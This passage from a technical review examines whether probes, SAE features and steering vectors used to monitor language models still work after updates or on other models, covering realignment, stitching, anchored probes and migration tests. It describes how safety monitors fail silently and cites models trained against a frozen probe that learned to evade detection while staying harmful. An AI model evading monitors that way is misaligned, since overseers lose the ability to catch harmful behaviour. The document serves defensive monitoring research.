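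Layer choice probably explains some of the big drops. In Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons of public models, the AUC changed by at most 0.006 at the layers they had selected before the update. At other layers it fell by as much as 0.106, or 0.157 with a weaker penalty on the probe's weights. But in eight of ten comparisons, no layer's AUC fell by as much as 0.05. Tsatsos also tried every layer, using a difference-of-means direction, and the worst loss was 0.030. Using a fixed layer is therefore unlikely to produce a rate of 43% on its own.

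Prompt format seems to matter less by itself. Shire and Kim used chat templates in half of their comparisons and averaged over the user's words, and the AUC didn't fall much there either. When they read the last token of the template instead, one probe's AUC fell by 0.048 after OLMo 2's first round of fine-tuning. They had also reselected the layer, so the drop may not be due to position alone.

**The type of update** is the hardest difference to assess, because evidence from public models suggests the opposite of what Duan and Tsatsos found. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probe's direction turned by about 44 and 34 degrees between two base Olmo models and their later versions, but by less than 4 degrees between the later versions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026)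 similarly found that probe accuracy in OLMo 2 7B changed most in the first round of fine-tuning and then levelled off. These results suggest that Duan's chat models, which were past that stage, should have changed less than Tsatsos's base models.

Narrow training data may disrupt a probe more than broad chat training does. Shire and Kim found some support for this when they fine-tuned a base Mistral model with LoRA on either general instructions or safety data, for the same number of steps. The safety data pushed the probe's false-positive rate five to seven times further from its target than the general instructions did, measured on a logarithmic scale. But the median loss of AUC over all nine of their fine-tunes was only about 0.009, a quarter of the LoRA loss in Duan's study. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and Shire and Kim do not explain the difference.

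Whether reinforcement learning alone makes probes fail is largely untested. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested probes on three or four public checkpoints trained that way, but their activations were almost identical to the base models' (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002, as expected for models that had barely changed.

### Predicting which probes will fail

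A developer with hundreds of probes may not be able to retest them all after each update. Duan trained models to predict each probe's loss from information available beforehand, such as the kind of update, the property being probed, the layer, the probe's original AUC, and how far apart the two classes were in the old activations.

Much of the change in a probe's AUC is easy to guess from past averages, since probes lose more on average after fine-tuning than after quantisation, and probes for personal data lose the most. Duan therefore compared the predictors with lookup tables of past average losses. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in AUC, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

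| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| one update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| one property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| one model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| one family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The predictor has a modest advantage, and the last row may exaggerate it. When Duan left out LoRA, the almost identical results for merged LoRA stayed in the training data. The predictor could use them, but the lookup table had no entry for LoRA and had to use broader averages. The study covered only two models, so it is unclear how well the predictions would work on a third.

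The ranking can help a developer decide what to test first, but it can't show that an untested probe is safe. If a developer could retest only 30% of the cells, the predictor would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the simpler methods.

### Repairing a probe without labels

The new probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in 42 cells. If a probe had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, that would bring it back to 0.948. Training new probes requires labelled examples, however. Realignment avoids this by translating the new activations back into the old coordinates:

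1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and record each pair of activations, x_old and x_new, at the same layer.
2. Find a matrix A that makes A x_new as close as possible to x_old, on average over the pairs.
3. Score new inputs with the old probe, as w·(A x_new) + b.

For example, suppose an update rotates the whole space by a quarter-turn, so that (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2) and (0, 3) becomes (−3, 0). The matrix that reverses this has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Before the update, a probe with w = (1, 0) gave the first prompt a score of 2. The same probe gives the new activation a score of −1, but if we apply the matrix to the activation first, the score is 2 again.

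Because w·(A x) equals (Aᵀw)·x, realignment is equivalent to giving the probe a new direction, Aᵀw, which here is (0, 1). The original direction, w, was learned from the labels that defined the concept, and the unlabelled pairs are used only to find where that direction has moved. One matrix per layer can therefore repair every linear probe at that layer.

Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The personal-data probes started with an AUC of 0.855 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 after realignment. The harmfulness probes started at 0.951 and reached 0.954 to 0.958. Duan's controls, random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, both made the probes much worse, so the benefit depends on matching the same prompt across versions.

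The count of 111 out of 111 is less impressive than these averages because the criterion was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or got back above 0.70. One that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71.

Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but recalibration normally keeps the scores in the same order, so it couldn't have raised the AUC. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the old alarm threshold still works.

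Shire and Kim checked whether the probe's threshold flagged the intended 1% of harmless prompts. Duan doesn't specify how to fit A, so they tried two ways: a general linear map with a penalty on large entries, and a map restricted to rotations and reflections. The actual rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with the general map and in 13 with the restricted map.

Resetting the probe's threshold was simpler and worked better for this purpose. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they report the result, the false-positive rate on other prompts came within 2% of its target. The new threshold doesn't restore detection, however. After chat training, the probe for one Mistral model caught 35% of harmful prompts at the corrected threshold, down from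 40% before the update. A developer may need both realignment to restore the ranking and a new threshold to restore the false-positive rate.

Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 in which realignment closed much of the gap after fine-tuning, but the realigned probe sometimes ranked examples worse than a newly trained probe, or even than the old probe left unchanged. No matrix can recover a distinction that the new activations no longer contain, and a map fitted to ordinary prompts may be wrong for unusual ones.

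A probe can also stop working if developers use it as a training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a frozen probe learned to avoid detection while remaining harmful. Repairing such a probe with unlabelled prompts would be risky, since the model may have changed its activations only on the harmful replies the probe was supposed to catch.

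Realignment also requires activations from corresponding layers of both versions on the same prompts. A developer can store the old model's activations on a fixed set of prompts before replacing it. An outside auditor would need the developer to share those activations and give access to the new model's internals. Someone who can only send prompts to the model and read its replies can't run the probe.

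## Can a mapping be carried to a differently built model?

A new release may have a different width, depth or tokeniser (the rule that splits text into tokens), and an old probe may not run on it. A probe with 4,096 weights can't score an activation with 5,120 entries. Layer 17 of a 32-layer model has no obvious counterpart in a 48-layer one. If the tokeniser changes, the two models' activations can't be matched token by token.

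A probe trained on one model can fail on another even when both have the same number of layers and the same activation size. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model's activations for trivia questions and applied them unchanged to the other model. The average AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing, while probes trained and tested on the same model averaged 0.97.

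A mapping can still cross over if researchers learn a translation between the two activation spaces, or if they express the concept in coordinates that both models share. (A crosscoder can also span two architectures, but it learns new features and doesn't carry an old probe across.)

### Learning a translation

Model stitching began as a way to compare image classifiers. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi ran pictures through the first layers of one network, passed the result through a learned linear layer, and finished the computation in the later layers of another. If the combined network still classifies well, the two networks represent pictures in compatible ways at the point where they are joined. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) notes that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

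Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the same idea to move features between language models. Let x be the smaller model's activation on a token and y the larger model's activation on the same token. They trained two maps together:

up(x) = Ux + u

down(y) = Vy + v

Training minimises four squared errors: up(x) against y, down(y) against x, and each round trip against its starting point. It requires ordinary text but no labels. With these maps, anything linear can move to the larger model:

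- A probe gets the new direction Vᵀw and the new offset w·v + b. This is the same step as in realignment within one architecture, except that V need not be square.
- A steering direction s becomes Us. The offset u drops out because steering adds a difference between activations.
- An SAE reads down(y) with its old encoder, and each feature direction d becomes Ud.

For example, suppose the smaller model has two dimensions, the larger has three, and V has rows (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). A probe with w = (1, 2) becomes (1, 1, 1). On the activation y = (2, 1, 0), the translated activation is (1, 1), and both versions of the probe give a score of 3.

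Chen and colleagues tested pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. Starting a computation in GPT-2 small and finishing it in GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, close to the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. For Gemma 2, starting in the 2-billion-parameter model and finishing in the 9-billion-parameter one gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone.

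An SAE carried between those Gemma models left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% on its own model. One reason is that its directions can't span more dimensions than the smaller model has. A carried SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, training from one reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch.

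Probes did better. An ordinary probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia was about as accurate on the 160-million-parameter one as a probe trained on that larger model. Chen and colleagues also transferred probes that use only a few SAE features and tested them on eight datasets. Most worked reasonably well unchanged, but those for programming code and for language did poorly. Retraining these probes on the same transferred features restored their accuracy, so the features still contained the information, but the old weights no longer suited them.

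Steering was similarly uneven. The researchers took vectors that make Gemma reply in another language and measured the share of replies in that language when the prompt didn't ask for it.

| Language | 2B model's own vector | Vector carried from the 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% |
| Polish | 62% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Carried vectors tended to work better for languages common in the web text used to fit the maps. That text contains little code or foreign-language writing, which might also explain the probe failures, though nobody has tested this. A carried vector can also outperform the model's own. On the 9B model, a carried French vector worked on 69% of prompts, while the model's own French vector worked on 9%.

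To test which features transfer between models, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. In GPT-2, features that stayed active across the rewrites, such as one for the last comma in a list, usually transferred well. Features tied to content mostly transferred either very well or very badly. A concept such as "harmful request" is tied to content, so its transfer is harder to predict. The models in each pair came from the same family and shared a tokeniser, so these results don't cover the hardest case, a new release from a different developer.

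### Translating into a space that already has words

The target of a translation can be a model whose activations already have a link to language. CLIP, for example, places pictures and text in one space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Concept*, ran ImageNet pictures through CLIP and through an ordinary vision model, then trained a linear layer to predict CLIP's activation from the other model's. To look for "red food", they embed phrases such as "a photo of red food" with CLIP's text encoder, average the results into a vector t, and score a picture with activation x by

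cosine similarity of (Mx + m) and t

where M and m are the learned layer. Once that layer exists, a new concept costs one phrase instead of a set of labelled pictures. For 28 visual attributes, the scores had an average AUC of 0.8. A classifier that used only those scores to distinguish ten kinds of object was 93.8% accurate, compared with 94.5% for one given the true attribute labels.

For a new vision model, only M and m need refitting. The concept is still defined in CLIP, so every model that uses that definition inherits CLIP's errors about what "red food" looks like.

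### Angles to a shared set of examples

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, need no learned translation. They use the anchors described earlier, with every model reading the same anchor inputs. Bakker and Louizos measure similarity to an anchor by the angle between two activations p and q:

angle(p, q) = arccos(p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖))

Suppose model B's activations are a copy of model A's, rotated by a quarter-turn.

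| | Activation in A | Angle to the new input in A | Activation in B | Angle to the new input in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | (1.73, 1) | | (−1, 1.73) | |
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | 30° | (0, 1) | 30° |
| Anchor 2 | (1, 1) | 15° | (−1, 1) | 15° |
| Anchor 3 | (0, 2) | 60° | (−2, 0) | 60° |

An ordinary probe with w = (1, 0) scores the input 1.73 in model A and −1 in model B. A probe trained on the angles gets the input (30, 15, 60) in both. The angles would also stay the same if B had extra coordinates that were always zero, or if all its activations were twice as long. They would change if B added the same vector to every activation. Real models are also not exact copies of each other, so only experiments can show whether their angles agree closely enough.

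Bakker and Louizos also avoid having to match layers, by joining the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring angles. For Llama-3.1-8B that vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, and comparing it with 300 anchors reduces it to 300 angles. They don't rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations have more influence on the angles. Each model uses its own tokeniser on the anchors, and setting up a new model takes one pass over them, without labels.

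### How much carries over

The main experiments used six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 300 anchors for trivia and 600 for safety. The maths experiment used 300 anchors and a separate group of four models. Each model in turn was the target. Bakker and Louizos chose which of the other models' probes to carry over to it by testing those probes on one another's models, without using labels from the target.

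The probes predicted the correct answer to a trivia question, whether a separate safety model would label the reply unsafe, or, 128 tokens into a maths solution, whether the solution would be correct. The last column of the table is the carried probe's AUC minus 0.5, divided by the same-model anchored probe's AUC minus 0.5.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, carried | Share kept |
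|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (trivia) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (trivia) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The average share kept was 85% for safety, 88% for maths, 91% for correct trivia answers and 99% for an easier task, predicting which option the model would choose. The carried maths probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target with labels. In a separate test on Llama models, a probe carried from a model with 1 billion weights to one with 70 billion reached 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model.

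These averages overstate how well a monitor would perform. In a related test, models judged whether a stored exchange from BeaverTails was safe. Carrying the probe to a differently built model lowered its AUC from 0.94 to 0.84, and its recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 82% to 60%.

In the refusal fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier, Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes were also more robust to updates to a single model. The table shows the range of average changes in AUC on XSTest across four versions of the training.

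| Model | Ordinary probes | Anchored, one layer at a time | Anchored, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

Much of the benefit may come from joining the layers rather than from the anchors. Angles don't change when everything rotates together, but in this test the anchors' activations came from the old model, so a rotation would not have cancelled. When Bakker and Louizos ran the anchors through the updated model instead, the joined-layer probes did no better overall and in several cases did worse. On the larger Qwen model, single-layer anchored probes mostly lost more than ordinary ones. An ordinary probe that reads all six layers at once would be a fairer comparison.

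### Do models converge on one representation?

A probe trained on one model can work on a separately trained model only if the two organise inputs in similar ways. One reason to expect this is the Platonic representation hypothesis, in which Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

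They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some training methods teach a network to recognise which observations occur close together. At the optimum, the activations f(a) and f(b) of two observations satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = ln(P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))) + constant

If lemons and the colour yellow occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm of that ratio is ln 4, or 1.39, whether a network learned this from photographs or from text. The two networks then have the same similarities between inputs. The argument requires each observation to correspond to exactly one event in the world, which isn't true of pictures and captions. In the paper's example, a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

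Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then calculated the share of neighbours that the two sets had in common. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

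Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, so that an input's ten nearest neighbours were much closer to it. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The models shared broad categories but arranged the details within them differently. Among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning benchmarks also no longer meant closer agreement with the vision model. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative.

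Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide and deep models can get high similarity scores by chance. They shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and used the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded as a threshold. They then rescaled the raw scores, so a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes (0.50 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.17. After this correction, measures of overall geometry no longer rose systematically with model size, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours still did. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction can remove the trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers, so the question remains open.

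Some similarity between models doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Measured similarity also depends on which maps are allowed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* warns that on a small sample, a flexible enough linear map makes almost any two models match. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by fitting their maps on millions of tokens.

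Most of the criticism concerns pictures and text, so it matters less for carrying probes between language models than for the hypothesis itself. In the 15-million collection, pairs of models of the same kind still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. Koepke and colleagues also ranked the distances between captions for the same category of picture in each of six language models. The rank correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98, and anchored probes rely on this kind of agreement.

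A probe may carry over to another model even when most individual anchors are matched incorrectly. Bakker and Louizos withheld the correspondence between the models' anchors and matched them using only their pairwise distances. Only 20.7% of the matches were correct, yet the carried probes kept more than 90% of their AUC.

### When the property is there but the probe misses it

The most dangerous failure is when the new model still represents the property but the carried probe can't detect it. In the TruthfulQA experiment, probes trained on Llama-3.2-3B worked well on that model, but probes carried to it had an average AUC of 0.46. On maths, probes carried to GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.52, while probes trained on it reached 0.79.

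A small example shows how this can happen. The old probe's score is the angle to anchor 2 minus the angle to anchor 1.

| Model | Prompt | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Old probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | harmful | 45° | 90° | 45° | 45 |
| Old | harmless | 90° | 45° | 45° | −45 |
| New | harmful | 60° | 60° | 45° | 0 |
| New | harmless | 60° | 60° | 135° | 0 |

In the new model, the angle to anchor 3 separates the prompts perfectly, but the old probe doesn't use that angle. Shared coordinates let the probe run on the new model, but they don't ensure that the concept has the same relation to the anchors in both models. A learned translation can fail in the same way, as the probes for code and language did before retraining.

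The problem may not be visible in the scores. If a monitor flags no harmful requests, there may have been none, or the monitor may have stopped working. Success on one property also doesn't guarantee success on another. Carried trivia probes reached an average AUC of 0.94 on GPT-OSS, even though carried maths probes failed there. GPT-OSS was the only mixture of experts in the maths experiment, which may have contributed to the failure, but it differs from the other models in many other ways.

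Probes are especially likely to fail when carried to a weak model. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56% of the two-choice TruthfulQA questions correctly. Across 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUC of probes carried to it was 0.98. In the Llama size test, the probe from the 70-billion-parameter model was at chance on the 1-billion-parameter model, although the smaller model's probe had worked well on the larger one. But measuring a model's accuracy requires labelled questions, which carrying a probe was supposed to make unnecessary.

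The distance from new inputs to their nearest anchor might serve as a warning sign that needs no labels. When safety probes were moved to a different model and dataset, they did worse going from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat (0.65) than in the reverse direction (0.80), and the Toxic-chat inputs lay further from the BeaverTails anchors. Bakker and Louizos leave to future work whether such distances can predict a failure. The failure in the table could not be detected this way, because all the new prompts except the harmless ones are as close to an anchor as the old ones.

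## What tests show that a concept has survived?

A migration test checks whether a concept mapping made on an old version of a model still holds on a new one. One measurement isn't enough, because people use mappings to monitor models, to steer them and to relate concepts to each other, and an update can break one use without affecting the others. The table orders six tests by how much they show.

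| Test on the new version | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The old probe ranks examples correctly | The old direction still separates the examples | All the scores may have shifted |
| The old threshold gives the old error rates | Alarms are as reliable as before on ordinary inputs | The probe may respond to wording or format |
| The probe ignores hard negatives | It detects more than surface features | The concept may relate differently to others |
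| Relations to other concepts hold | The concept still includes and excludes the same things | The model may no longer use it |
| Removing the feature has the same effect | The model still uses it as before | Adding it may do something else |
| Adding the feature has the same effect | Steering still works | The feature may not activate by itself |

Passing a later test doesn't guarantee passing an earlier one. Some directions steer a model well but are useless for monitoring.

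### Tests of reading

The ranking test depends on the quality of its labels. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe's ability to recognise harmful requests doesn't show that it predicts how the model will respond to them. A harmful request is still harmful after an update, but the new version may answer it differently, so researchers need to collect new labels for the model's behaviour.

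AUC takes no account of the threshold, so the second test needs its own measurement. Shire and Kim propose a check that requires only stored harmless prompts. It treats their scores as normally distributed and estimates the false-positive rate from the mean μ and spread σ:

estimated rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

where T is the old threshold. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 on the old version, a threshold of 2.33 gives a rate of 1%. If the update raises μ to 0.4 and σ to 1.1, the estimate is 4%. The check raises an alarm when the estimate at least doubles or at least halves. In 156 comparisons of single layers, it caught 92% of the cases where the real rate had changed that much and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUC caught 2%.

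Individual decisions can also change while the error rate stays the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two 4-bit copies of one model on 1,000 maths questions. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but one copy was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the questions. The equivalent test for a monitor is to count both the prompts it newly flags and those it no longer flags.

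Hard negatives are examples that lack the concept but closely resemble examples that have it. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes meant to detect instructions that an attacker hides in text an AI agent reads. On the standard evaluation, a classifier that used only the text's length and its position in the conversation reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless hard negatives, and adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut this rate to between 3% and 16%. A probe that relies on position could pass the ranking test on every new version of the model without detecting the attack.

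Testing whether a relation between concepts has survived requires examples of more than one concept. If requests for weapons instructions are a kind of harmful request, the harm probe should flag them in both versions of the model. If it flags a smaller share of them in the new version while its overall detection rate stays level, that would suggest that the general concept has lost part of its range, as happens when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) absorbs a general feature into a specific one. This tests only whether the relation can be read from the activations, not whether the directions control the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered parent categories from the activations of four models, with accuracies of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, but in Qwen3 14B the directions often gave only weak control over the words the model predicted.

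### Removing a feature and its match

Ablation tests whether a feature affects the output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used it to test whether matched features do the same job. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of an image model, sampled features from each, and paired them with features in the other SAEs by direction. The test has three steps:

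1. Subtract one feature's contribution (its strength times its direction) from the activations, run the later layers, and record the change in the model's output, δ.
2. Do the same with the matching feature from the other SAE, and record the change δ′.
3. Compare the changes over many images:

output error = sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖² / sum of ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, if δ is (2, 0), then (1, 0) has an error of exactly 0.25 because the effect is half as large. So does (2, 1), which has the full effect plus an unrelated change.

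| Image model and layer | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

SigLIP, like CLIP, matches pictures with text. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. In a third control, which used SAEs trained on artificial activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. Li chose the bound of 0.25, and this choice affects the shares. For layer 11 of DINOv2, the share is 61% with a bound of 0.1 and 75% with a bound of 0.5.

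Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li also tried a cheaper rule that compares the two contributions at the edited layer:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rca

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, a is the activation similarity defined earlier, and r is the matched feature's overall strength divided by the first feature's. With r = 1 and c = 0.95, the error is 0.20 if a is 0.95, but 0.86 if a is 0.6. So two features with almost the same direction can still fail the test because they are active in different places.

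A rule that predicted a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based only on the cosines of the features' encoder and decoder directions was wrong for 57 to 86. On layer 6 of DINOv2, the layer rule added 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 for the full test. Li devised the layer rule after seeing the first results, but its advantage held on new images and on a second sample of features. The rule was wrong about one pair across three sets of images. That pair's layer error was 0.18 but its output error was 0.45, so agreement at the edited layer doesn't guarantee agreement at the output.

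These experiments changed only the SAEs' seeds, not the image models. The test could be extended to two model versions with three additions, though this proposal still needs testing. First, the outputs would need a common form, such as log-probabilities over the same vocabulary. Second, because the later layers would also differ, one would need to compare the realigned contributions at the edited layer as well, to distinguish a changed feature from a change in how later layers use it. Third, the test should start with features that already pass between seeds on the old version. Otherwise, 30% to 88% of pairs could fail even if the update had changed nothing.

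### Matches that never activate

Sometimes removing a well-matched feature has no effect because the feature is inactive when the concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network that represents 22 known properties well in eight dimensions, trained SAEs on it, and matched each property to the feature with the nearest direction. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when their property was present.

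Only one of the 17 features behind the 77% result had a cosine above 0.90, Bal's own threshold for a match, so the result is not a failure rate for good matches. A repeat of the experiment counted only matches above the threshold and found that 3 of 18 features were inactive in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in a good one. In a published SAE for GPT-2, 7 of 83 concepts cleared a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matched features was never active.

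The two failures in the good SAE occurred despite cosines above 0.999. The toy network stored pairs of properties in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the SAE learned one feature, (1, 0), for both. Bal's matching ignores sign, so each property matched that feature almost perfectly. But ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the feature never activates for the property at (−1, 0), and removing the feature has no effect on that property.

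Steering with the same feature works very well. Adding a negative multiple of (1, 0) produces the property at (−1, 0). In one case, steering moved the intended property 310 times as much as it moved the others on average. All five opposed pairs in the two SAEs showed this split between reading and writing. Bal therefore recommends validating a feature separately for monitoring and for steering. The easiest check is to count how often the feature activates on examples of the concept, which would have exposed all five cases before any intervention.

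### How much depends on the SAE

Bal's properties were artificial. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested real features that are active only on a single word and its variants, so their meaning is almost beyond dispute. They removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing these features lowered the score significantly more than removing comparable features did.

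The strength of this evidence depends on the SAE. For Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope SAEs, but in 18 of 25 with BatchTopK SAEs. Cho and colleagues also checked whether the word stayed within a factor of two of its old rank when they read the predictions directly from the edited layer. It did for 91% of the Gemma Scope features and 68% of the BatchTopK features. The figure was 96% to 98% for a third family of SAEs, but those are for Llama-based models, so the SAEs may not be the reason it was higher.

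If the type of SAE changes along with the model, a feature may seem to have lost its effect only because the SAE is different. Cho and colleagues advise repeating the ablation whenever the type of SAE changes. Both versions of the model should also be tested at the same depth, because removing features from late layers lowered the word's score more directly, while removing them from early layers disrupted more of the later layers.

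### Adding the feature

A steering test needs control vectors of the same length, since a large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for one task with four such controls. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and the controls had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the controls had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, so it failed a test that it would have seemed to pass without them.

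*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) gives direct evidence on versions by comparing base models with their post-trained successors. The truthfulness direction was very similar in both, and the base model's direction still worked for interventions on the successor. The refusal direction had changed, and the base model's direction had limited effect on the successor. Probes for refusal were the most stable in Duan's experiments, but those experiments began with chat models and tested only whether the concept could be read from the model, so a developer who needs to steer refusals can't rely on that stability.

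### Why finding no difference isn't enough

Suppose a monitor catches 30 of 50 harmful prompts on the old version of a model and 25 of another 50 on the new one. Its detection rate has fallen by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 29-point fall to a 9-point gain. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, but the detection rate may have fallen by almost half. A test with fewer prompts would be even less likely to detect a problem.

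An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing important has changed. The developer first chooses a margin m, the largest change that wouldn't matter in practice. The two versions count as equivalent only if the data rule out both a fall and a rise larger than m. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the change must lie entirely between −m and m. For a monitor, only a fall may matter.

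Singh gives the number of paired examples needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero:

n = (2.49 × s / m)²

where s is the spread of the differences between the versions on individual examples. For right-or-wrong answers, s is about the square root of the share of examples on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on 12%, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,900 examples, and a margin of 1 point four times as many. If the true difference is d, then m − |d| replaces m, and the number rises steeply as d approaches the margin. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance.

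The margin should be justified and chosen before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin makes any two models count as equivalent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48, and repeated the analysis with 3 and 7. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used 0.03 for probe scores, twice its tolerance for variation between a model's best layers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins after seeing the results, but treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be.

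Angles between directions have the same problem. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out how similar two estimates of one unchanged direction should be if each uses half of the examples:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples per group before the split, ρ is the distance between the groups in units of their spread, and d is the number of dimensions. For one layer of a small Qwen model, the formula gives 0.982 with 89 examples per group and would give 0.92 with 20.

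Varshney then compared the refusal direction before and after quantising that model. At 4 bits, the cosine between the two directions was 0.965. Within the 4-bit model, the cosine between estimates from two halves of the examples averaged 0.980, with a spread of 0.005, so the direction had turned by more than noise could explain. At 8 bits, the cosine between the original and quantised directions was 0.9999. Varshney reports detecting no movement but doesn't claim that the direction was preserved, because the test could detect only a drop of about 0.01 or more.

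### A worked migration test

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a harm probe for version A of a model and wants to use it on version B. Before testing B, the developer writes down what would count as survival:

- the AUC changes by less than 0.02;
- the false-positive rate stays between 0.5% and 2%;
- detection of hard negatives and of weapons requests changes by no more than 5 percentage points;
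- removing the concept's direction changes refusals by the same amount as before, to within 10 points.

The reading tests use 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. The table's last column shows detection after the developer resets each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

| Probe | AUC | False positives, old threshold | Harmful prompts caught, old threshold | Caught, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
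| Original, on A | 0.950 | 1.0% | 50% | 50% |
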